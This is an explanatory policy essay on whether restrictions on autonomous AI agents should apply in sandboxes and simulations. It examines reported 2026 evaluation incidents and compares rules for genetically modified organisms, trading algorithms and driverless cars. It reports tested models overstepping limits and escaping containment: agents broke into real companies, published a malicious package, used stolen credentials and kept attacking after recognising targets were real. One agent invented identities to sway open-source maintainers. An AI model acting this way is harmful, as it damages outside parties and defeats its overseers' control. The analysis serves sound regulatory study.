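# Simulated and real-world settings in rules for autonomous AI agents

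## Sandboxes, simulations and real-world access

Within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models being tested had reached the open internet and compromised outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026). Lawmakers and lawyers have since disagreed about whether rules written for finished AI products also cover tests that reach real systems.

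Rules for autonomous AI agents may forbid certain actions, or allow them only on conditions such as human approval, monitoring or a report to a regulator. Whoever drafts such a rule has to decide whether it also applies to an agent working in a simulation or on an isolated computer. This is difficult partly because people use the same few words for quite different arrangements.

### How an agent acts

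*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, describes agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals, with only limited human oversight. Today's agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a command line, a browser, or an email or payment account. The model writes a request, for example to run a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

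An agent affects the world only when software carries out its requests, so testers usually put a barrier at that step. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a free program called Inspect for running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the closed environment and sends the model's commands into it. The model itself also runs elsewhere, and the barrier confines the effects of its commands.

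UK AISI grades this isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code at all. Host isolation is meant to stop the agent from taking over the computer running the test. Network isolation controls what the agent can reach beyond that computer, including the internet. An environment can be strict on one axis and lax on another, so a regulator learns little from being told only that a test was "sandboxed". A rule about harm to outsiders should focus on live access, meaning any path by which an agent can affect real networks, accounts, money, machines or people.

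### Made-up content and closed connections

A simulation is a setting whose people, companies, money or machines are made up. A sandbox is a computing environment built to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The two often occur together, which is probably why people treat them as one thing, but either can occur without the other. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, an agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), most of the company's cybersecurity evaluations run without an internet connection. Those tests combine fictional content with closed connections.

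| | Closed connections | Open connections (live access) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up content | An agent attacks a fictional company on a network with no route to the internet | An agent attacks a fictional company from a machine that can also reach the internet |
| Real content | An agent edits a copy of a real presentation on an isolated virtual computer | An agent runs an office shop with real stock, customers and money |

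In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude a small, real vending business to run in its office. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were small but real. Gardhouse and colleagues call the shop a "routine evaluation", so a rule that exempted "testing" would have exempted an agent trading with real people, while a rule that exempted closed environments would not.

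A sandbox that contains real content but has no outside connections is a milder case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses editing a presentation as its example of sandboxed work. If the presentation is a copy of a real one, there may be a privacy question about who sees it, but the agent's changes stay in the sandbox.

The dangerous cell is the top right one, a fictional scenario with an open connection. This was the setup in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during fictional exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. At the office shop, everyone knew the money was real. By contrast, an agent in a fictional hacking exercise is told to attack, and if it also believes its surroundings are invented, it has a reason to treat any system it finds as part of the exercise.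 Staff also have less reason to watch closely. Anthropic conceded that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". An exemption for fictional scenarios would cover this cell but exclude the harmless editing of a real presentation.

Some arrangements fall between simulated and real-world settings. A digital twin, for example, is a computer model linked to a real machine or plant by a flow of data. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a survey of test environments for software and robots, cites security research showing that this link can give attackers more ways in. An agent that appears to be adjusting a simulated pump may be able to reach the real one, depending on how the two are connected.

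### The regulatory sandbox

"Sandbox" came into AI from computer security, where it meant running an untrusted program with restricted permissions. Singh and colleagues list later uses, including simulators, cyber ranges and regulatory pilots. The regulatory use causes the most trouble for anyone drafting a law, because lawyers already have a settled meaning for the word.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal programme for trying out products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator announced the first in 2015, for financial technology. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen's review of the decade that followed, describes the basic idea as a limited launch with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, firms typically apply for a place, join a small cohort for three months to two years, and report to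 the supervisor as they go. The same paper cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI.

None of this requires a technical barrier. Many of these programmes exist so that companies can test products with real users. For instance, according to ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, Utah's programme let the healthcare company Doctronic try out an AI service that refills prescriptions, a departure from the state's usual rules on medical practice. In the table's terms, that is real content on an open connection. The regulator's supervision and limits on the trial protect the public. Allen doubts that this is a good trade-off, because the available evidence suggests that regulatory sandboxes help the participating firms but doesn't show whether anyone else benefits.

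Singh and colleagues write that technical containment and regulatory supervision can reinforce each other but "are not the same object". Their definition of an AI sandbox still includes environments "supervised in the real world". That breadth suits a paper about what evidence a test can supply, but a law that used the same definition to exempt sandboxes would also exempt field trials on members of the public.

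### Why developers test agents with the safeguards off

Developers test agents before release to find out what a new model can do, which they need to know to choose its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this reason. The safeguards around a released model normally include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring of how people use the product. The model has usually also been trained to refuse certain requests.

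These protections interfere with tests of capability. If a model fails to break into a test machine while its classifiers are on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. If the model does have the skill, a user who later bypasses the classifier could use it to harm someone. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the July incident, said it ran the evaluation without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal abilities.

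Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, argues that the worst behaviour testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations err towards underestimating the danger. Testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse, reduces that error but does not remove it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also supports access to less restricted models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), its signatories undertake to give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. A rule that required every agent to run with full safeguards at all times would conflict with that undertaking.

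Developers vary in how many safeguards they remove for testing. In Anthropic's July cases, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training; OpenAI's models also had a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened, and that testing without them "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". During such a test, the sandbox has to provide the protection that several layers of safeguards provide in a product. This weakens the intuition that a test is less risky than real use, especially since the agent may be a stronger model than any on sale.

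### Why the walls have openings

A sandbox is safest with no outside connections, and some tests run that way. Other tests need internet access. Modern software depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries, so an agent asked to build or repair a program will often need to install some. Other tasks involve looking things up on the web.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company's test environments could give an agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Package requests were meant to go through an internal store so that the agent's machine never had to contact a public registry directly. Certain workloads could also read web content through a separate, controlled cache. Some workloads had stricter rules than others. OpenAI says the design balanced security against usefulness, based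 on its understanding of the threat at the time.

UK AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some ran Python code securely but kept the agent from using the internet or files, and it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need in a long task. An agent in a sparse test environment also may not show how it would behave in a more realistic one. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access brings against the risk. When OpenAI tightened its controls after July, it acknowledged that this came "at the cost of research velocity".

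Defining a closed environment as one with no outside connection excludes some useful tests, but drafters who allow "limited" connections must specify the limit and who checks it.

### Leaks and escapes

Agents under test have reached real systems through leaks, where someone left a path open by mistake, and escapes, where the agent defeated a barrier meant to contain it. Anthropic drew this distinction, saying that its own models had gone out through "an open path", whereas OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of isolation. Press coverage has tended to blur the two. The Next Web, for example, wrote that all three companies "had models escape".

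The difference between a leak and an escape affects what a rule can usefully require. A leak takes no special skill from the agent, and a tester who tries the connections beforehand has a good chance of finding it, so the people who set up the test are fairly plainly responsible. An escape depends on how capable the agent is relative to the barrier. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, and no inspection can be relied on to find an unknown flaw. Because checks before the test mainly address leaks, guarding against escapes also requires someone who watches the test and can stop it.

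ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that UK AISI ran a cybersecurity test with internet access switched on and the developers' classifiers switched off. The institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents. In the most serious, an agent invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The institute said the attempts failed, and it found no resulting harm and no escape. Live access was part of the test's design, so no barrier failed. An exemption for closed environments should not cover such a test, however carefully its organisers run it.

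### Three answers

Legislators have broadly three options when deciding whether a rule that restricts what agents may do should apply to agents in simulated or closed environments.

Rule-makers can exempt simulated tests. Breaking into a fictional company on a closed network harms nobody, and banning such exercises would leave developers to discover a model's dangerous abilities after its release. The EU's AI Act already excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exclusion applies once a model gets out of its test environment. Any such exemption relies on the tester's description of the test, which can be wrong even when the tester believes it, as when Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that their environments were closed.

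Rules can treat testing like any other use. Nobody then has to argue over where testing ends, or gains anything by calling a deployment a test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave a reason for this approach when he told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", even before a public release. But a flat ban on hacking by agents would also ban the evaluations that measure whether they can hack, and compulsory safeguards would make those measurements unreliable.

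Rules can instead vary the duties according to how strong the containment has been proven to be, so that a well-sealed test carries light obligations and a test with live access carries most or all of those that apply to ordinary use. Engineers already reason this way. UK AISI holds that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes. The difficulty is that somebody has to produce the proof and somebody competent has to check it, probably again for each new model.

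The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal EU investigations of the two companies could open as early as December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

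## What a restriction on agents is meant to prevent

A legislator who restricts AI agents may want to prevent damage an agent does, the existence of a model with dangerous skills, the theft of such a model, or bad habits a model learns in training. A closed test environment protects people well from an agent's actions but hardly at all from the existence of dangerous skills. The case for a simulation exemption, which frees agents in simulated or closed environments from some or all of a restriction, therefore depends on which harm the legislator wants to prevent.

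### Damage done by an agent's actions

An agent can delete files, spend money, break into a computer or harass a stranger, but only if it has live access. A closed environment removes that access, and therefore the risk, for as long as it stays closed. The tester may still lose a test machine, but they chose to run that risk.

Making a scenario fictional does not protect real systems. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the agent's fictional target had the same name as a real company. The agent took login details from that company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, an agent published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the agent did not know existed. A rule that only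 forbade agents to target real organisations would not have protected that company, because the agent never targeted it.

An agent's work in a closed environment can also cause harm if people later use it outside. If an agent writes a faulty program in a sandbox and an engineer later installs it in a hospital, the sandbox does not prevent the resulting harm. But someone has to decide to use the program, and a rule can apply to that decision without applying to the test.

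### A dangerous capability

Some rules target a model's capabilities, whether or not it has used them. Those capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the developer can copy and run elsewhere. If a developer trains a model to break into fictional companies on an isolated network, the finished model can attempt the same thing on an open one. Isolation keeps the model from hurting anyone during training, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the capability itself.

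*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a capability risk that arises entirely within the developer. If agents can automate a company's research, competition may push the company to hand them most of its software research and development. Each generation of models could then help build a stronger one. This could happen without customers or a product launch, so a rule covering only released models, or only agents with outside connections, could miss it.

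Drafters should separate training from evaluation, because training changes a model's weights, whereas an evaluation normally leaves them unchanged and measures the capabilities the model already has. Exempting closed evaluations from a rule on capability is a fairly small concession, but exempting closed training gives up most of the rule. A phrase like "testing and development" exempts both.

### Theft and copying

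Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes policies in which companies respond to such dangers by promising to have stronger security in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

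A sandbox does little to stop an outside thief or a dishonest employee. The thief would target the servers that hold the model's weights, and in a setup like UK AISI's, those servers are outside the sandbox.

A sandbox reduces the chance that a model copies itself out, because an agent with no connection to the company's servers cannot fetch the weights. Anthropic reported that no Claude model copied itself out in the July incidents. It had run the evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This separation was useful even though the agents could reach the internet. A drafter worried about copying should therefore ask whether an agent can connect to the developer's own systems as well as to the outside world.

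Agents that do ordinary work inside an AI company need some access to its systems. METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the report, METR concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside a company, to pursue goals the company might not share. An exemption for everything that happens before release would also cover these agents, even though they do real work in an environment that is not closed.

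### Habits learned in training

Training often rewards a model for completing a task. If the reward doesn't depend on how the model completes it, the model may learn to ignore limits that its makers cared about but did not build into the score. In a related failure called goal misgeneralization, a model pursues a goal it learned in training in situations where its makers did not intend it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* cites OpenAI's July incident as a sign of this. In that incident, a "hyperfocused" model devoted a great deal of computation to one narrow challenge and used stolen credentials along the way. This reading is plausible, but a model's behaviour in an evaluation does not show which part of training produced it.

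Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In a different test, a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

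A closed environment keeps a badly trained model from hurting anyone while it learns. However, any bad habits it learns stay in its weights and can reappear when it is used elsewhere. Simulation could even strengthen these habits if a model spends months in settings where attacking whatever it finds has no consequences. But simulation is also the safest place for developers to train such habits away. Anthropic says it will direct more training at the behaviour that led to the malicious package. A rule aimed at habits would do better to cover what training rewards and penalises, in both closed and open environments, than to restrict where training happens.

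### The case for lighter treatment

Those who defend allowing tests before release argue that developers need to find out what a new model can do. The conditional promises that Painter describes depend on such tests, because a company that has promised stronger security above some level of ability has to test whether a model has reached that level.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that UK AISI evaluates models only on a voluntary basis. It argues that the institute could not defend the country if anyone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people across most tasks, and proposes that Britain prohibit developing such systems. This is a good argument against relying on evaluations alone. But it gives no reason to make evaluations harder to run, and officials enforcing the prohibition would need them to find out which models were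 close to superintelligence.

The next argument is that a closed test harms no outsider. This is true by definition, so the practical question is how often tests that are meant to be closed turn out not to be. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at outside organisations. That rate is low, but it is a poor guide to the amount of harm, since a single run can affect many people. In one of the six, the agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into a real company's application. The figures support light duties for tests that someone has shown to be closed, but offer much weaker support when the organisers only believe the test is closed.

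Heavy duties might also drive out academic and independent testers. Audits, licences and insurance cost a small organisation nearly as much as a large one, and a university group has less money than a large developer. If only developers could afford to run tests, they would be judging their own models. Anthropic says its outside partners assess its models independently and offer more diverse test environments than it could build alone. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the July incidents, with wide-ranging access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

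But independence does not make a test safe. All three July incidents involved an environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside partners, and Anthropic concluded that such vendors need the same increased monitoring and hardening as developers. An exemption for small or independent testers would have covered the environment where the failure happened. Duties that increase with live access would protect these testers better. A doctoral student who tests a small model on a computer with no network connection would have to prove little more than that the computer is offline. Shared facilities could lower the cost for groups that need more than an offline computer, and Singapore AISI lists secure evaluation infrastructure among its research priorities.

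### The case against

Opponents of an exemption can reply that skills learned or shown in a simulation carry over to the real world. The July incidents partly support this, since models that Anthropic had assigned to attack fictional companies broke into real ones using basic techniques. The objection seems decisive against an exemption for training where the rule concerns capability. It is much weaker against an exemption for closed evaluations where the rule concerns conduct, because the evaluation does not usually add to the model's skills and the rule applies in full once the agent has live access.

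Connecting a tested agent to the real world can also take very little. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model in UK AISI's test on the live internet was Claude Mythos 5, which was also involved in one of the incidents the company disclosed in July. The model needed only a connection, not new training, to go from a fictional exercise to the live internet. One party left that connection on by mistake, and the other switched it on deliberately.

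A drafter can make the exemption lapse as soon as there is a connection. This works for UK AISI's test, because the institute knew about the connection, but less well for Anthropic's. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic and Irregular could therefore have claimed an exemption in good faith for about three months. The drafter can deal with this by making the exemption depend on whether the environment was actually closed, regardless of what the tester believed, and by requiring a check before the test starts.

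Another objection, which Lagodinsky raised with MLex, is that the danger begins before a product reaches the market. *Control Failure*, Dillingham's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that companies have the most capable and least restricted versions of their models before release, so a regulator that approves each model for sale, as a medicines agency does, acts too late. Dillingham wants continuous, independent monitoring of the companies' internal work and considers an audit every six months far too infrequent.

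This is a strong argument against an exemption that lasts until release, but it leaves room for one based on containment. An unreleased model with internet access puts outsiders at far more risk than an unreleased model on a sealed network. Dillingham does not propose to stop the tests, and continuous monitoring could be combined with lighter restrictions on what an agent may do in a closed test. Monitoring would also show whether closed tests had stayed closed.

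### Proposals to ban certain agents

Some proposals would prohibit developing certain agents, which raises the question of whether anyone could still study them in a sandbox. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on how the program runs. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then calls tools that people have written, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

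Mitchell and colleagues assess how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. They find benefits as well as risks, but argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. They base their analysis on earlier research, product descriptions, news reports and reasoning about likely effects, and do not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

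Most of the harms in the paper come from agents in use, such as a drained bank account, leaked conversations or false posts on social media. These harms result from an agent's actions, and a closed environment can prevent them. Yet the paper argues against developing fully autonomous agents, and its main text makes no exception for sandboxed research. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the view that such agents could help people understand human intelligence or solve global problems, and answer that humans should always keep some control. That is a reason to contain a fully autonomous agent, but it does not by itself show that nobody should build one for study.

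Mitchell and colleagues' definition also leaves the status of a sandboxed agent unclear. The text defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent whose code can run only inside a secure sandbox might not be fully autonomous. The five-level scale has no such condition, and an ordinary coding agent reaches the top level by writing and running a new program. A legislator who copied the scale into law would ban much current software, including most agents in cybersecurity tests. Using the text's wording instead would require establishing whether a given sandbox could hold a given agent. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents cannot override the constraints people set, and someone would have to try those methods on capable agents in a contained setting.

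*A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, aims in its first phase to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One condition for that phase is that no AI should be capable of breaking out of its environment. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who directs the nonprofit ControlAI, explained that all other limits on an AI system assume it stays where its developers put it, so they are worthless if it can leave. His example was an OpenAI model that was given a broken hacking challenge, got past one layer of its test setup, and solved the challenge another way. The model never left the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out.

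A general simulation exemption would make no sense in a rule against models that can get out of sandboxes, because it would treat the sandbox as sufficient protection. As Miotti describes the rule on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, developers must not intentionally build such models, and if they discover the ability, they must remove or constrain it. If they can do neither, the model should not exist. The company bears the burden of proof, and it can hardly discover the ability, or prove its absence, without putting the model in a closed environment and seeing whether it gets out. The rule would therefore still require testing, under strict conditions.

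Whether a model escapes depends on the barrier as well as the model, so a legislator would need to name a standard environment or test and update it as models improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests forbidding systems "designed to escape enclosure". That rule needs no standard test, but it depends on what the developer intended, so it would not have covered Anthropic's July incidents, which were leaks.

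Critics of *A Narrow Path* have focused on a different condition, which would stop AIs from improving other AIs. One commenter called it either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful, but was more favourable to the plan's other conditions. Its defenders replied that the ban covers only systems "found via mathematical optimization", not software written by humans. Another commenter objected that this still includes nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. Narrowing the kinds of system a ban covers is another way to reduce its burden, whatever setting those systems operate in.

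### Two rules compared

Suppose a legislature prohibits agents from making a payment or entering into a contract unless a person has approved it. The rule exempts environments in which no payment or contract can take effect outside the test.

Suppose a company builds a simulated online shop, gives an agent simulated money and has it make 10,000 purchases. Without an exemption for simulations, someone would have to approve each purchase. The approvals would make nobody safer, and they would keep the company from learning how the agent spends money when nobody is checking, which is what it most needs to know. The exemption lets the test go ahead, and the public has the same protection as before because the agent's first purchase with a real payment card still needs approval.

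The exemption also works fairly well when people make mistakes. If an engineer accidentally links the imaginary shop to a real account, payments can take effect outside the test and the exemption no longer applies, even though everyone still thinks the money is imaginary. The loss appears in the account, a spending limit can cap it, and the company can compensate whoever lost money.

Now suppose the legislature adopts a rule on capability: *no one may train an agent that can, without human help, break into a well-defended company network in more than half of its attempts.* It adds an exemption for training in simulated or closed environments.

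Any developer could set up practice networks full of invented companies and train a model on them until it succeeds nine times out of ten. Because all the training took place in a simulation, the developer would have complied with the rule, but it would now have a model that can do what the legislature wanted no model to do. Connecting that model to the internet later would not break the rule either, because running a model is not training it. Practice networks are also the natural place to train this skill, since training on real companies would be a crime. The exemption therefore covers almost all the conduct that the rule was supposed to prevent.

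If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would commit each party not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and not to permit activities that materially advance towards it. Using a simulation would therefore not exempt a developer.

The capability rule needs a provision for measurement. To know when a model is approaching the limit, the developer has to pause training at intervals and test how often the current version succeeds in a closed environment. The legislature can permit these tests if the developer does not use the results to train the model further in the forbidden skill. It should also require training to stop some way below a 50% success rate, because a test may not reveal everything the model can do.

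## How other fields regulate contained tests

Lawmakers were deciding how to treat contained tests long before AI agents existed. Laboratories grow modified microbes behind airlocks, financial firms test trading software away from live markets, carmakers test cars in simulation, and weapons scientists simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers. The legal rules differ for each, and people drafting rules for AI agents can learn from what triggers legal duties in each field, who checks the containment and what happens after a breach.

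### Genetically modified organisms

The EU has one directive for work with genetically modified organisms inside the laboratory and another for work outside it. *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms such as bacteria and viruses, which means modifying, growing, storing, moving or destroying them behind specific containment measures. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), amended since, covers "deliberate release", the intentional introduction of any genetically modified organism into the environment without such measures. Neither directive has a general exemption for research. A university that only keeps a modified strain in a freezer has duties under the 2009 directive, because storage is a contained use.

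How heavy those duties are depends on the risk. Before starting, whoever is responsible for the work assesses what harm the organism could do, how severe it would be and how likely. The assessment puts the work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, and each class has a matching level of containment. For laboratories, some of the minimum requirements are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
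|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry through an airlock | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Filtered air | No | No | Outgoing air, with exceptions | Incoming and outgoing air |
| Dealings with the authority | One notification for the premises | Notification of the work | Written consent before the work starts | Written consent before the work starts |

For the two higher classes, if the premises have already handled work of that class, the authority has 45 days to decide. Otherwise it has 90. If the right class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies lighter ones. Drafters of AI rules could borrow this rule about doubtful cases almost unchanged, since there is nearly always doubt about what a new model can do.

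The laboratory makes the first assessment, but the authority reviews the class and the containment, inspects the laboratory and can suspend the work. Laboratories must also test their equipment and, when necessary, look for live organisms outside the primary containment. The equivalent for an AI test would be to monitor the outside network for the agent's traffic as well as check the sandbox's settings. This might have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests sooner.

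Under the contained-use directive, an "accident" is a significant, unintended release that could endanger health or the environment. The laboratory must immediately tell the national authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, and how it has responded. National authorities alert any other EU country that could be affected, and the European Commission keeps a register of accidents and their causes. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must exist before work begins, and the bodies that an accident would affect must receive information about the plan without having to ask. The laboratory cannot keep its risk class or containment measures confidential.

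The directive allows exemptions for particular types of micro-organism, though the list of exempt types was still empty when the EU adopted the 2009 text. To qualify, a type must be unable to cause disease in healthy people, animals or plants, and it must do no harm to the environment even if a significant amount gets out by accident. This requirement is much more cautious than a simulation exemption for AI agents, which lifts restrictions on the assumption that the containment will hold.

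Deliberately releasing a modified organism, for instance by planting a trial crop, requires written consent. The application includes a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan, and the authority has 90 days to answer. Under the European Union's "step by step" approach, developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale, taking each step only if earlier results show that it is safe. A product needs satisfactory field tests before it can go on sale, and the first consent to sell it lasts at most ten years. If someone releases an organism without authorisation, the national government must stop the release, begin any necessary clean-up and inform the public.

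### Trading algorithms

Trading software can do damage within seconds of being connected to a market. Britain kept the EU's detailed rules for this software when it left the EU. The version published by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set out clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading.

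The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires firms to run these tests in an environment separate from the "production environment". It defines production with a list that includes traders' software and hardware, order routing to exchanges, market data and the databases the system depends on. A firm therefore can't call an environment a test environment if it shares order routing with live trading. A rule for AI agents could contain a similar list of live connections.

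Regulators do not have to approve each test. The firm checks the separation itself and remains fully responsible for the testing, even if it rents the test environment from a vendor or an exchange. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could not have passed responsibility for its July incidents to Irregular, its testing partner.

The regulation also limits the harm an algorithm can do once it leaves the test environment. Before deployment, the firm sets limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of exchanges it may use. The firm then monitors trading in real time and must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Supervisors can ask for details of the algorithm and its testing, and can penalise a firm whose controls were inadequate.

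The American broker Knight Capital made a costly software deployment error in 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, Knight had moved a piece of code in its order router in 2005, which broke a function it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 it incorrectly deployed new code to the same router, and on 1 August certain customer orders triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

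In 45 minutes, the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and it did not act on them that day.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC criticised its procedures for testing and deploying code and its lack of a simple check comparing orders leaving the router with orders coming in. That check could have caught the problem whatever its cause. Better isolation during testing would probably have helped less, because the broken function caused damage only after the faulty deployment to live equipment. Rules on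 AI agents should require a similar safeguard when an agent gains live access, such as a cap on payments or on the number of outside systems it may contact.

Knight bore most of the loss, which gave other brokers a strong reason to improve their controls. If an AI developer's agent breaks into a stranger's database, the stranger may lose much more than the developer, so the developer's self-interest is a weaker safeguard.

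### Driverless cars in California

California adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without a driver, and only then applies to offer the cars commercially.

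California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines "testing" as operating a vehicle on public roads, so manufacturers don't need a permit to test a car in a computer simulation or on a private track. But before a car goes on public roads, the manufacturer must test it in controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, the roads and conditions it will encounter. The manufacturer judges whether the results show that the car is safe enough.

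In the first stage of road testing, a trained driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over immediately. The manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Before testing without a driver, it must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver in the car. It also needs a communication link to the car and a way for emergency services to reach its staff within 30 seconds. It may carry members of the public during tests but cannot charge them.

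Before public deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 test miles under the permit that matches the vehicle. A driverless car needs at least 100,000 miles in all, split evenly between two testing stages, and heavy trucks need ten times as many at each stage. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and the DMV can consult outside experts about it. Permission covers only the conditions in the application, so a company must apply again and drive more test miles to add a new type of road or a new area.

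A company that wants to change the terms of its deployment permit may support its updated safety case with data from virtual simulation, but simulated miles do not count towards the minimum. During road tests, it must report every system failure that made the driver take over, "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened if the driver had not.

Companies have tested on a large scale despite needing permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, under the previous version of the rules.

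After an incident, the DMV can move a company back a stage or restrict part of its operations. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but acts immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing in 2023 but could still test with a safety driver, according to a DMV statement carried by Automotive Fleet.

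In November 2026 the DMV imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, whose cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department barred the cars from California freeways under both the deployment and driverless-testing permits. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until the company corrects the problems.

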